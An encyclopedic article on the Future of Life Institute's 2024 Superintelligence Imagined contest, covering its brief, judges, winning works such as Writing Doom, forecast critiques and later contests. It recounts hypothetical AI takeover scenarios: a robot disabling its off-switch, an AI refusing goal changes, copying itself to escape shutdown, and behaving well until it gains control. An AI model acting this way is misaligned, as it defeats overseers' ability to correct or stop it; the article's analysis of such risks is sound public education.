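# The Future of Life Institute's Superintelligence Imagined Creative Contest

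## What the contest asked for and how it was judged

Superintelligence Imagined was a contest for creative works that explain superintelligence and the danger it might pose to the general public. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, ran the contest between May and October 2024 and paid for the prizes. It received more than 180 entries, including films, posters, stories, video games and a graphic novel. Six entries won prizes totaling $70,000.

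FLI was founded in 2014. It is best known for a 2023 open letter, endorsed by the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, that called for a six-month pause in advanced AI development. FAD Magazine, which reported the contest's launch, also credits FLI with working on the Asilomar AI Principles and the European Union's AI Act. The later projects FLI lists include a public statement on superintelligence and a study by its director, Anthony Aguirre, on why superintelligent agents would absorb power rather than grant it.

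FLI uses "superintelligence" to mean any AI system that outperforms even the most expert humans across a very wide range of cognitive tasks. It could be one very powerful system or many weaker ones working together. It might come from new training methods, or from a less capable system that improves itself, with each version helping to build a better one. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a less demanding standard, meaning AI at least as good as humans at essentially every intellectual task. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend. FLI worries most about systems that are highly capable but badly aligned.

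### The brief

Entrants had to help an audience of their choosing answer the question "What is superintelligence, and how might it threaten humanity?" FLI gave its own answer in the contest brief on the page of the Future of Life Institute's *Superintelligence Imagined* (2024). If people create agents more capable than humans in every way, FLI wrote, "humanity should expect to lose control by default". Humans might then lose their power over events and possibly go extinct. "By default" means that humans lose control unless somebody does something specific to keep it. FLI left the argument for this claim to a reading list.

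FLI complained that the public already worries about AI but rarely discusses superintelligence. It hoped the entries would reach people new to these ideas and prompt them to think about what superintelligence could do to the things they care about. In the launch notice, Aguirre called art a powerful tool for this kind of education. But FLI had already decided that superintelligence was dangerous, and it wanted works that would convey the danger.

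### The 10% forecast

To show that the matter was urgent, FLI told entrants that AI researchers see a 10% chance of such a system by 2027. In a note beside the number, FLI specifies that the prediction is for "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) and cites a survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The survey collected forecasts from 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues, 1,714 of whom answered the question about HLMI.

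In the survey, HLMI arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This is broader than FLI's definition because it also covers physical work and adds a test of cost. It sets a lower bar in one respect, since it compares machines with human workers rather than the best living expert. A machine could meet FLI's definition without being able to wire a house, while one that counts as HLMI, on a loose reading of "human workers", could still be worse at mathematics than the best mathematicians. The 10% could therefore be too high or too low for what FLI defined. Grace and colleagues also told respondents to judge feasibility and to assume that science would continue without major disruption, whereas FLI wrote of a chance that the system "will be developed".

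Respondents to the same survey also estimated how likely it was that AI vastly better than humans in all professions would exist within a given time after HLMI. Such AI is closer than HLMI to what many people picture as superintelligence. In the peer-reviewed version of 2025, which has the same title, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report median answers of 10% within two years and 60% within thirty. FLI's definition of superintelligence is less demanding than "vastly better", so it falls somewhere between the two.

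The number is also uncertain. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities, and the researchers fitted a curve to each set and averaged the curves. Such an average can reach 10% because a minority expects HLMI very soon. The answers also depended heavily on wording. Respondents asked to supply years for fixed probabilities gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years, while those asked to supply probabilities for fixed years gave it the same chance within 34. When Grace and colleagues asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the 10% date moved from 2027 to 2037 and the 50% date from 2047 to 2116. They could not explain the gap. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), experts also have no track record of predicting AGI, so nobody can check their calibration. FLI copied the figure correctly, but it is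 best read as a record of what researchers thought in October 2023.

Some forecasters now give far higher odds. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Their definition is close to FLI's, and the deadline is nearly the same. Their biggest single piece of evidence is an estimate by METR, an AI evaluation group, that the leading AI developer Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate. They published in a hurry and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

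Other forecasters expect a long wait. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a panel's forecasts for AI that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, an easier test than FLI's. The median expert still gave only an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100, and named 2050 as the likely year if that happened. Superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, said 2047.

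Recent experience counts against the slower group. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had underestimated it and superforecasters had underestimated it more. The panel's own experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. A model had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May. These near-term misses don't settle when superintelligence will come, but anyone writing the brief today could defend a number well above 10%.

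### The case against the premise

The Future of Life Institute's *Superintelligence Imagined* brief included a reading list of eleven items, and FLI listed three of them as arguments against the risk from superintelligence. One, by David Krueger, collects rules of thumb for doubting the risk, while the other two make their own arguments.

The more detailed one is *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022), by Katja Grace, who also led the survey. It begins by setting out the argument it disputes ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). According to that argument, superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals, because systems that do so are useful and because training may produce them even when nobody intends it. Those goals will probably be terrible by human standards, since nobody knows how to specify good ones or instil them reliably. Such systems could also take control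 of the future, either quickly or by slowly accumulating power. This is roughly the reasoning behind FLI's phrase "by default".

Grace then lists gaps in the argument, and allows that some of them can probably be filled. Systems can pursue goals to different degrees, from a thermostat to a machine that always does whatever maximises some quantity. Only a system near the second extreme has a reason to seize every resource within reach, and customers may prefer one that raises a company's profits in ordinary ways. The second step has gaps too. Humans differ in their values, so an AI whose values were slightly off might be no worse than a stranger in charge. Nobody knows how close an AI's values would need to be to human ones. Machine learning already captures what faces look like with few gross errors, and Grace thinks it might capture human values about as well. A system with short-term goals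 would also have little use for conquest, just as someone playing a timed chess game has no reason to stop and gather resources.

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued more bluntly, in Scientific American's 2019 article *Don't Fear the Terminator*, that people confuse intelligence with the urge to dominate. Humans have both because they descend from violent primates, among whom intelligence helped individuals gain status and reproduce. Intelligence helps achieve a goal but doesn't determine what the goal is. AI never went through natural selection, so it has no survival instinct and will serve whatever goals people set. Zador and LeCun thought that talk of a robot takeover drew attention away from likelier harms such as autonomous weapons and lost jobs.

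Defenders of the risk argument answer that a machine needs no such instinct. In 2019, Stuart Russell illustrated this to LeCun with a toy model in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee, a nearby human might switch it off, and the robot has a button that disables the human. The best plan for getting the coffee includes pressing the button, even though the robot has no wish for power. LeCun replied that people clever enough to build such a machine would be unlikely to give it such a crude objective without safeguards. The disagreement is then about whether designers can foresee the safeguards they need and get them right before a very capable system is running.

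Grace's list also drew a point-by-point reply, *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* (Jenner and Treutlein, 2022). Jenner and Treutlein argued that existing work had already addressed the objections, or that the objections did not apply to a slightly different version of the risk argument. They also argued that current alignment methods were probably not good enough to prevent a catastrophe.

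Russell's example refutes the claim that only evolution could produce a drive for self-preservation. It is weaker evidence about real systems because it assumes a perfect maximiser, and Grace's first doubt is whether AI will resemble one. There are serious arguments for and against FLI's claim about losing control, and the brief states it with more certainty than the debate justifies.

FLI did suggest that entrants might want to address some of the counter-arguments to its view, because their audience might not share that view even if the entrants did. Doing so was optional and was not part of any judging criterion.

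### Rules, criteria and judges

The contest opened on 31 May 2024 and closed on 31 August, and FLI announced the winners on 25 October. People of any age and country could enter for free, but to receive a prize they had to be somewhere FLI could send money. Any medium was eligible as long as the entrant supplied an English version and hosted the work online. FLI said it especially wanted less usual forms such as games, graphic novels and fiction. Teams of more than five needed FLI's approval. Entrants could submit any number of works but could win only one prize. They could use AI-generated material if they disclosed how and where.

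Entrants kept the rights to their work but gave FLI a permanent, worldwide, royalty-free licence to host and distribute it. Any work FLI featured had to be free to view on its site, so someone planning to sell a game might need to make a free demo. FLI wanted new material, so entrants could not publish their submissions before the results, except to let the judges see them.

The judges scored entries on three criteria. The first was how effectively a work conveys the risks of superintelligence to its intended audience. FLI called this the most important and warned that entries weak on it were very unlikely to succeed. It suggested that entrants research their audience and test a prototype, but required neither. The second was scientific accuracy and plausibility, partly because FLI thought an unrealistic scenario was unlikely to make anyone take the issue seriously. The third was accessibility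 and portability, meaning how easily a work could reach many people in many settings without losing its force.

Because of the ban on early publication, the judges had no view counts or public reactions for the finished works, so they must have been predicting reach when they applied that last criterion. FLI did not state this, and it is only an inference from the rules, but it fits a remark by one judge, Elise Racine, who wrote of a runner-up's video that "once public, it has strong potential for broad impact".

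The Future of Life Institute described its nine judges as leaders in the science and communication of AI risks. Their biographies lean heavily towards communication:

- Ben Cumming was FLI's own communications director.
- Emily Schwartz was a partner in a strategic communications firm and had appeared on a panel with Aguirre earlier that year.
- Sofia Pires came from advertising and brand strategy.
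- Beatrice Erkers ran a programme on hopeful futures at the Foresight Institute, a technology nonprofit, where she had earlier been director of communications.
- Eddy Altmann was chief technology officer of a nonprofit for socially minded creative work.
- Justin Liang headed compliance for Google's hardware division.
- Nell Watson advised several organisations on AI ethics and had just published a book on the subject.
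- Elise Racine was an artist and an Oxford doctoral student working on the governance of new technologies.
- Alexis Harrell was a graduate student who taught AI governance.

None of the judges' biographies mentions technical research on machine learning. The panel was better placed to judge whether a lay audience would follow a work than whether its account of AI was right. Cumming's seat gave the sponsor, FLI, a direct vote. FLI may have originally planned to have a second vote on the panel, because the launch notice in FAD Magazine called Aguirre a "contest judge". The final list omits him, and FLI's contest page gives no reason.

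FLI had planned to award five prizes of $10,000 each. After seeing Suzy Shepherd's short film *Writing Doom*, it added a $20,000 grand prize for the film, which brought the total to $70,000 for six winners. Teams had to split their winnings. Seven more entries received honourable mentions, which came with a lasting place on the contest page but no money.

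## The winning works and the judges' comments

The grand-prize film, *Writing Doom*, is a 27-minute comedy about television writers. Its maker, Suzy Shepherd, is a British film editor and director. Her profile on Shortverse, a short-film website, lists the BBC, the World Health Organization and the University of Oxford among the organisations she has made films for.

### Writing Doom

Shepherd's characters write a political drama about future technologies and British intelligence. Their executives want an artificial superintelligence (ASI) as the villain of season six. Max, a newcomer who writes fan fiction about the show and is doing a PhD in machine learning, has to explain what that means. The others need a villain that the heroes can beat after a struggle, so they keep looking for the ASI's weak points, and the sceptical objections come up naturally. They get through about fifteen, with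 jokes in between, in under two minutes each. Shepherd discussed humour, brevity and getting feedback in the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Suzy Shepherd on Imagining Superintelligence and "Writing Doom"* (2024).

The writers first doubt that such a villain could exist. Max answers with the self-improving AI described in FLI's brief. The writers also hear that intelligence has no theoretical limit. Physics probably does set one, but the argument requires only that humans are nowhere near it.

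One writer then objects that a machine can't want anything. Gail, the show's technology consultant, replies that "want" is a useful shorthand. Genes don't decide anything, but they act on the world in ways that help them spread, and an ASI could pursue a goal in the same sense. This is a good answer because the danger depends on what the system does, not on whether it feels anything.

Max says the AI's goal could be a bad one because people find it very hard to specify exactly what they want. A colleague suggests "win at chess" as a goal that could hardly go wrong. In machine learning, Max says, this becomes "increase the probability of winning at chess by as much as possible". Stockfish, a chess program that no human can beat, does no harm with such a goal because it can only play chess. A far more general system might work out that extra computing power and electricity would improve its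 play, and take them from homes and hospitals. The internet would go down, food supplies would fail and millions would starve. The system would always have more to learn, because chess has more board states than the universe has atoms.

The last detail is wrong. Chess has very roughly 10^44 legal positions, far fewer than the about 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. The number of possible *games* does exceed the number of atoms. The point still holds, since no computer could work through 10^44 positions either.

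Shepherd has used chess to adapt the paperclip maximiser, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns everything within reach into paperclips because making them is its only goal. Chess suits a general audience better, since most people know that computers already beat humans at it. In both versions, the system never reaches a point where it has done enough, and its goal gives no weight to hospitals.

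Max skips a step, though. Stockfish chooses among chess moves, and getting better at that would not make it start choosing among power stations. Somebody would have to build a system that acts in the wider world and still pursues only one quantity. Katja Grace's first doubt about the risk argument is whether training would produce such a system. When a colleague says that a chess program is unlikely to behave this way, Max switches to an AI that takes over the world's computers to test every possible cancer drug. That example explains why people might give an AI wide powers, but not why the AI would ignore everything else they care about.

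The best reasoning in the film answers the objection that a clever machine would know what people meant. Gail points out that humans know what their genes "meant" by making sex pleasant, and invented condoms anyway. Max adds that a chatbot has to know roughly what humans value to predict text, but knowing values is different from holding them. Developers can't simply order a system to hold human values. They reward or discourage its behavior in training, and a system that shares their values may behave exactly like one that only appears to.

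The comparison with genes also has a more hopeful side, which Shepherd doesn't explore. Evolution succeeded in part, and training might also instil much of what developers intend. A character twice protests, "But I do want to have babies," but the others move on each time. Max is also inconsistent about AI goals. He says that a chatbot really wants to predict the next word, but later admits that researchers have "basically no idea" how goals form in current AI.

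Max uses an analogy to explain why developers who can't read a system's motives might not be able to rely on watching it and switching it off when it misbehaves. He asks a colleague to imagine being five years old, inheriting a multi-billion-dollar company and having to hire an adult to run it. The child can try out the candidates, but a dishonest one will behave well until he controls the company. The test also favours flatterers, because the child may prefer them to an honest adult who would forbid ice cream for dinner every night. The analogy fits AI development less well because the adults arrive with their motives already formed, whereas developers shape a system's motives, however clumsily, and can try to look inside it.

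Some of the film deals with arguments on FLI's reading list. A writer who says that an ASI would have no survival instinct is told that it can't win at chess if someone turns it off. Stuart Russell made the same point to Yann LeCun with his example of a coffee-fetching robot. Gail gives a reply of sorts to David Krueger's list of rules of thumb for doubting the risk. She agrees that dismissing fears of new technology is usually right, but says that a scientific mind starts with the rule of thumb and then keeps thinking. The film spends much less time on Grace's objections. Max says that some of the best counter-arguments claim people misunderstand how goals or utility functions work (a utility function scores outcomes by how much an agent prefers them), and the conversation soon moves on.

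The writers next propose locking the ASI in an underground computer with no internet connection. Max compares this to Neanderthals imprisoning Einstein, who would eventually persuade one of them to free him. Max is assuming that intelligence brings almost unlimited powers of persuasion, and a colleague complains that nobody can keep winning the argument by saying the machine is smart. Gail makes the stronger point that nobody would lock it up in the first place. Companies already connect their models to the internet and let them deploy code, because a useful AI needs access to important things.

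The writers then play a game in which one team represents humanity and the other the ASI. The humans ask the ASI to let them change its goal, and it refuses, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill. One player compares the goal to music, which people wouldn't give up merely because hearing evolved for other purposes. The ASI might see destroying humanity the way a musician sees cutting down a tree to make a guitar. The humans try force, but the ASI has copied itself onto a million hard drives. They then try shutting down every power grid, but that would require the whole world to cooperate against an enemy it can't see.

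When pressed on how the ASI would kill everyone, Max says he doesn't know. He can't predict Stockfish's moves either, but he knows he will lose to it. He is right that one can predict the winner without predicting the moves, but people trust Stockfish to win because it has a long record of winning from equal positions. An ASI has no such record against humanity, and humanity would start with nearly all the pieces: the factories, the power stations and the armies. Stockfish would lose if it began with only a king and two pawns. Max's case therefore depends on the story of the five-year-old, in which people hand over the pieces before they see the danger.

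Max concludes that people "lose control by default", which is almost the wording of FLI's brief. Unlike FLI, he immediately adds that the arguments are "really fuzzy" and that this may not happen. The producers then allow an ordinary AI story, and the writers decide to set the season in the present, with heroes who try to pause the arms race while researchers catch up. FLI called for something close to this in its 2023 open letter.

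Pluimers (2025), in a blog post also titled *Writing Doom*, quoted eleven YouTube comments on the film. Several viewers singled out the five-year-old or the guitar. One wrote an extra joke scene in which Max shows Gail a plan for killing everyone, she agrees that nothing could stop it, and the others never get to read it. This suggests that the viewer noticed the missing explanation. The blogger chose comments that were interesting, so they may not be typical.

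Shepherd later wrote in *Seat at the Table*, a forum post about her next film, that AI stories, hers included, tend to be "doomy to the point of demotivating". She wanted the project after that to make preventing disaster look attractive. She also wrote that she finds it hard to gauge a film's effect, and that anecdotal reports about *Writing Doom* had been extremely helpful.

### The five $10,000 winners

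*The Great Plan*, a multimedia work by the German writer Karl von Wendt, tells a different story about losing control. Von Wendt also composed its music. A president announces a plan made by a superintelligent AI, and the audience is ecstatic. The people who have to carry it out begin to wonder why it needs so many new data centres and why nobody may ask questions. Von Wendt never reveals what the plan is. People obey the AI because it promises good results, so it doesn't have to break out or fight anyone. The story therefore doesn't rely on superhuman persuasion or an unexplained method of killing, the weakest parts of Max's case. Sofia Pires, one of the judges, also saw themes of surveillance, inequality and authoritarian rule in the work.

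*ZARA MARS*, a graphic novel by Marcus Eriksen, Vanessa Morrow and Alberto Hidalgo, takes place in 2052 on a nine-month voyage home from Mars. Captain Zara talks through a "mindlink" with Sarvajña, the ship's sentient ASI. They discuss malicious users, rogue AI, how to align an AI's values with human ones, and whether an AI could be benevolent. The book comes with a discussion guide for high-school and college classes. Making a superintelligence one of the two main speakers lets the creators present both risks and benefits through conversation, though this friendly, articulate machine is very different from the indifferent one in Shepherd's film.

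Two of the winners were explanatory videos. Dr Waku, who runs a Canadian YouTube channel of the same name, interviewed Yoshua Bengio about misuse, misalignment and loss of control. Dr Waku told the Future of Life Institute that Bengio would probably not have taken part without the competition. Zeaus Koh and Nainika Gupta made the other video for Young Asian Scientists, a youth-led studio. They used LEGO stop-motion, animation and skits to explain to young viewers what superintelligence is, how people might reach it and what could follow.

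Effct, an American team of six, designed magazine covers from the future that show the rise of superintelligence and the threats it could pose. Each cover has a description and a list of works cited for readers who want the evidence. The judge Emily Schwartz liked the nostalgia of the format and thought the covers would be easy to translate, display at large scale or post on social media.

### The honourable mentions

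Four of the seven runners-up were explanatory videos. Ramiro Castro used football to make the same point as Shepherd's chess example, with a superintelligent AI called Messi that endangers humanity without meaning any harm. Gavin Raffloer and Aaron Reslink made a nine-minute video about how an ASI might replace, outmanoeuvre and manipulate people, ending with a call to action and links to alignment groups. Troy Bradley made a film of more than 34 minutes that places superintelligence in the context of humanity's distant past and future. *Lethal Intelligence Guide*, by an anonymous creator, is an 80-minute animated course in existential risk, part of which predated the contest.

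Michael Backlund and Alexandra Sfez wrote *Beyond Control*, a short story in English and French for readers aged 16 to 25. Four scientists accidentally create an AI and have little time to agree on what to do as it rapidly approaches superintelligence. Jurgen Gravestein's *This Is Not A Game* is a retro-style quiz game about the myths, hopes and risks of superintelligence. The judge Ben Cumming enjoyed it but wanted an explanation after each correct answer, since a player who guesses right learns little.

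*Ctrl+Cmd*, by a seven-person Filipino team called Seven Sardines, is the more ambitious of the two games. The player runs a technology company, chooses its AI research projects and tries to build up its AI while managing the effects on society. Justin Liang, who judged it, found it easy to use and gave it high marks for creativity. But nearly all technological progress seemed to him to lower the "benefit to humanity" score, and the links between projects and scores looked "ambiguous, sometimes faulty", which left him confused about what caused what.

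This matters more in a game than in a video, because players learn how the game's world works by watching how their choices change the score. If almost every advance hurts humanity, players learn that progress is bad. FLI doesn't claim that, and the lesson leaves out the dilemma that makes the subject hard, which is that the same research can bring large benefits and large risks. Players also can't learn which projects are dangerous if the causes of score changes are unclear. The game may only need rebalancing, since another judge, Beatrice Erkers, called it a prototype.

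| Medium | Prizewinners | Honourable mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Film or video | 3 | 4 |
| Multimedia story | 1 | 0 |
| Poster series | 1 | 0 |
| Graphic novel | 1 | 0 |
| Short story | 0 | 1 |
| Video game | 0 | 2 |

Film and video make up seven of the thirteen works, or eight counting *The Great Plan*, which one judge described as a video. FLI had said it would love to see more games, but neither game won money. Little can be concluded from this, because if FLI had picked the six winners from the thirteen at random, both games would have missed out about 27% of the time. FLI also hasn't said how many games people entered.

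### What the judges liked and disliked

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) printed two comments on each work, 26 in all, from a panel of nine judges. It chose which comments to print, shortened nine of them and published no scores, so readers can't tell how close the voting was or what the other seven judges thought of each work. FLI kept some sharp criticism, even of winners, so the comments are more than advertising. But the judges work in communications, ethics and policy, and they were guessing what would suit teenagers or people who know nothing about AI.

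Length was the most common complaint. Eddy Altmann struggled to stay engaged for the whole of *Lethal Intelligence Guide* and suggested splitting it into a series. He gave similar advice about the Bengio video. Erkers would have preferred Bradley's film at 7 to 12 minutes. Liang suggested 10 to 15 and wrote that the film's length had reduced its "accessibility" score. No other published comment links a particular flaw to a score. Erkers praised the length of the nine-minute video but doubted that anyone would watch all of it, and asked for colour.

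None of the judges complained about the length of *Writing Doom*, though it is only seven minutes shorter than Bradley's film. Altmann praised its different perspectives and high production quality, and Pires praised its script. The judges may have minded length less when characters were arguing than when a narrator was explaining, but this is only a guess, since the published works include just one drama of this kind.

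Several comments praise hopeful elements in the works. Erkers loved that *Beyond Control* was "not all doomy", liked the mention of benefits in Raffloer and Reslink's video, and called the recommendations at the end of Koh and Gupta's "very constructive". Most of this praise is hers, and she runs a programme on hopeful futures, so it is weak evidence of what the panel as a whole thought. Liang also praised *Beyond Control* for a balanced debate about harms and benefits.

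The judges also disagreed about how much accuracy to give up to make a work easier to follow. Alexis Harrell called the predictions in *ZARA MARS* "relatively accurate" and excused some sensationalism because readers expect it in a comic. Pires found the book plausible but thought a broad audience would need more explanation of protein folding and the Turing test, which tests whether a machine can pass for human in conversation. More explanation would make the book longer, and length was the judges' most common complaint. Elise Racine accepted an exaggerated example in Castro's football video because it reflected real discussions in AI safety, though she wanted a few more examples. Effct came closest to solving the problem by putting the detail beside the pictures, where readers could skip it, and Altmann praised the covers for showing complex issues without an "information overload".

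## How the contest fits FLI's other contests and campaigns

In 2022, two years before it asked artists to explain the dangers of superintelligence, FLI ran a Worldbuilding contest that offered prizes for imagining advanced AI going well. Worldbuilding is the craft of inventing a detailed, consistent fictional world as a setting for stories. Entrants had to invent a version of the real world in 2045 that they would want to live in.

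### A good future with AGI

The Future of Life Institute set the outline of the future that entrants to its Worldbuilding Contest had to describe. In that world, AGI has existed for at least five years and is transforming one sector after another. The United States, the EU and China hold an uneasy balance of power, with India, Africa and South America rising behind them. There has been no major war or other global catastrophe. Anthony Aguirre, FLI's director, admitted in the podcast episode *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI's Worldbuilding Contest* that these rules conflict, because machines that can do most human work ought to change politics a great deal. Entrants had to resolve this conflict by explaining how people had kept control of AGI and which institutions had helped.

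Each entry had four parts. The first was a timeline with two events and one statistic for every year from 2022 to 2045, or about 70 items. Entrants also wrote two stories of 750 to 1,000 words, each following someone through a day in 2045, and answered a set of questions in under 250 words each. The last part was an original piece of art, video, music or other non-text media. The timeline was probably the hardest part to fake, because describing the route to a happy ending year by year shows where the author doesn't know what happens next.

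The judges picked 20 finalists, and the public had a month to comment and vote before the judges ranked them. First prize was $20,000, with two second prizes of $10,000 and fifteen smaller ones. FLI increased the prizes for larger teams because Aguirre thought that splitting a fixed sum discourages people from working together. A team of five would get double, so first prize would give each member $8,000. FLI dropped the increase for teams in 2024.

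In all, 352 people in 144 teams from 44 countries took part. Anna Yelizarova, who worked on the contest with Aguirre, wanted to hear from people outside FLI's usual circle, but some of the winners came from within it. CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022) announced a second prize for a joint team from two Cambridge research centres, one of which studies existential risk.

Mako Yass, a self-described "stray philosopher-designer" from Auckland, won first prize with a world called "To Light". FLI described it in an episode of *Imagine A World* (2023), a podcast series about eight of the entries. In this world, dove-shaped drones hand out a free, AI-designed pill that cures most diseases and greatly extends life. People can upload their minds, and everyone owns a nearly equal share of the world's resources. Humanity gets there safely because AI developers submit their systems, before release,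 to tests that reveal the systems' real intentions.

The story relies heavily on those tests. In *Writing Doom*, the five-year-old heir can't find an honest manager because no such test exists. Yass has usefully identified what a good outcome would require, but nobody yet knows how to build it. FLI said it didn't endorse the ideas in any of the worlds.

"Hall of Mirrors", a third-prize winner that the Future of Life Institute also featured in the series, depicts a flawed world. People develop AGI but keep it away from practical affairs. Narrower AI improves medicine and therapy, but inequality persists and society splits into media bubbles that can't agree on anything.

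### Goals and warnings

Aguirre argued for the contest by comparing society to a parent. A parent has to imagine a child being run over to prevent it, but one who imagines only disasters will never weigh risks against opportunities. He thought societies had stopped choosing goals and were drifting wherever technology and markets took them. As an example of imagination producing results, he cited a 2019 FLI meeting where 40 or 50 people did a similar exercise and came up with the idea of AI assistants that have a legal duty to serve their users, as doctors and lawyers do. The exercise led to two published papers.

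Yelizarova said that films and books have "bombarded" people with dystopia, and that people would work harder for the future if they could see something worth working towards. Hopeful futures are also harder to invent, because the writer needs answers to real problems.

FLI's 2022 claim that media images of the future are "overwhelmingly dystopian" and its 2024 complaint that the public rarely hears about the basic danger of superintelligence can both be true, though they seem to conflict. *Nineteen Eighty-Four* is about a tyrannical state, and most killer-robot films are about malice. Someone could watch many of these films without encountering the point of Shepherd's chess example.

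Some evidence supports the 2024 complaint. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) reports a finding by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers working on AI safety. The foundation found that the public ranks existential risk last among its worries about AI, behind job losses and damage to human relationships. But people may rank it last because they have heard the argument and don't believe it, in which case better explanations would achieve less than FLI hopes.

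The two contests reflect conflicting views of what motivates people. Yelizarova expected gloom to discourage people from acting, whereas the 2024 judging criteria gave most weight to conveying risk and none to offering a remedy. Suzy Shepherd moved towards Yelizarova's view after making *Writing Doom*. FLI published no evidence for either approach when it launched the contests.

The 2022 and 2024 contests otherwise had different purposes. In 2022 FLI wanted ideas, including policies and institutions it might pursue itself, while in 2024 it wanted teaching materials. It also remained interested in hopeful stories. *FLI June 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022) announced a follow-up with Hollywood, Health and Society and the Writers Guild of America East, for television pilots set in a future that most people would like to live in. In 2026 FLI was still saying that positive visions are "in short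 supply".

### The "world-first" claim

The Future of Life Institute's description of Superintelligence Imagined as a "world-first creative contest on the risks of advanced Artificial Intelligence" is wrong as worded, because a small contest called AI Fables ran in 2023. It invited short stories that taught something about the challenges or opportunities of creating safe AI, drew between 33 and 40 submissions, and offered prizes of $1,500, $1,000 and $500. Richard Ngo won with "The King and the Golem", a story about why it is so hard to justify trusting anything. The runner-up, Alexander Wales, wrote about people deferring to an AI that makes better decisions than they do until small errors add up to a calamity, a theme close to that of *The Great Plan*.

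The 2024 contest may have been the first on this subject to accept any medium, and FLI could defend that narrower claim. AI Fables was much smaller, took only writing, and covered opportunities as well as risks.

### Keep the Future Human

FLI's third contest, in 2025, promoted Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*. FLI summarises the essay as arguing that it is time to "close the gates" on AGI and superintelligence and build powerful but controllable tools instead. Aguirre sees the danger in systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy. He proposes tracking the computing power that goes into AI, capping it, making developers strictly liable for the most dangerous systems, and setting safety standards that rise with a system's capability.

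Aguirre's 2022 ground rules required every good future to include AGI, but in 2025 he wanted nobody to build it. He may not have changed his mind, since the rules were for a thought experiment. Still, entering "To Light" again in 2025 would have meant arguing against the essay.

| | Worldbuilding (2022) | Superintelligence Imagined (2024) | Keep the Future Human (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Find futures worth working towards | Explain the dangers of superintelligence | Spread Aguirre's argument and motivate action |
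| Task | Four-part account of a good 2045 with AGI | One work in any medium | One digital work of 20 minutes or less |
| Judges | A panel, using public feedback on finalists | Nine judges, one from FLI | Aguirre and FLI colleagues |
| Prizes | Up to $100,000 | $70,000 | More than $100,000 |
| Entries | 144 teams | More than 180 | More than 300 |

The rising number of entries is weak evidence of growing interest, because a worldbuilding entry took far more work than a poster or a short video, and in 2025 FLI gave a $30 voucher to anyone who referred another entrant.

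Several rules changed in Future of Life Institute's *Keep The Future Human Creative Contest* (2025). Works could take no more than 20 minutes to enjoy, and written pieces were limited to about 3,500 words. The 2024 judges' most common complaint had been about length. FLI's suggestions for entrants included a video essay of 10 to 15 minutes, the length Justin Liang had recommended for Troy Bradley's film, and a set of short videos, similar to what Eddy Altmann had proposed for *Lethal Intelligence Guide*. These comments may have led to the new limit, but FLI hasn't said so. The limit would have excluded *Writing Doom*, the best work of 2024, which runs for 27 minutes.

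FLI also encouraged entrants to submit a distribution plan stating who the audience was, where the work would appear and how people would find it. A strong plan raised the accessibility score and could earn a grant of $500 or more for promotion. FLI warned that a broad audience is harder to reach than a specific one. Many of the 2024 entrants had named the "general public" as their audience, and in the published comments from that year, no one asks for a distribution plan.

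The change of judges matters more. With it, FLI moved from education, with a strong point of view, to campaigning. In 2024 eight of the nine judges came from outside FLI, and scientific accuracy was one of three criteria. In 2025 Aguirre and his colleagues judged the entries, and FLI dropped the accuracy criterion. The first criterion was now whether a work showed an understanding of the essay and served the contest's goals, which included to "motivate action in the real world". The 2024 brief had suggested that entrants deal with counter-arguments, but an entrant in 2025 who found a flaw in the essay had little reason to mention it to a panel that included its author.

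Future of Life Institute's *Wrapping up 2025* (2025) lists five grand prizes of $10,000. Three went to games, which had won no money in 2024. In *The AI After Tomorrow*, by Beatrice Malfa and Paolo Tognozzi, two players cooperate to find four ways of containing an AGI before six disasters occur. Radina Kraeva's *The Alignment Game* puts the player in charge of AI policy for seven decisions that lead to one of six futures. In Nick Shapiro's *The Choice Before Us*, the player runs an AI company whose breakthroughs help humanity but also push its systems closer to AGI. Judging by that description, Shapiro's game includes the dilemma that *Ctrl+Cmd* lacked.

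The other two grand prizes went to Vin Sixsmith and Renzo Stadhouder for a 3D animation about the essay's four measures, and to Vaibhav Jain for a short story about a safety researcher at a leading AI company who is terrified that the company will win the race. FLI also named ten runners-up and nine special-prize winners.

### From contests to campaigns

FLI used fiction as a warning well before it invited the public to write any. Its *Communications* page lists two short films about autonomous weapons, which FLI says have more than 75 million views between them, and *Artificial Escalation*, a drama about AI in the command of nuclear weapons. In 2025 FLI began paying other video makers through a Digital Media Accelerator. Ben Cumming, FLI's communications director and a judge of the 2024 contest, told The Philadelphia Inquirer in April 2026 that the accelerator had funded 30 projects. According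 to its application form, FLI plans to spend $100,000 a month, more than the whole 2024 prize fund. FLI's featured videos for June 2026 include *A Seat at the Table*, apparently Shepherd's next film, so FLI may have found a lasting collaborator through the contest.

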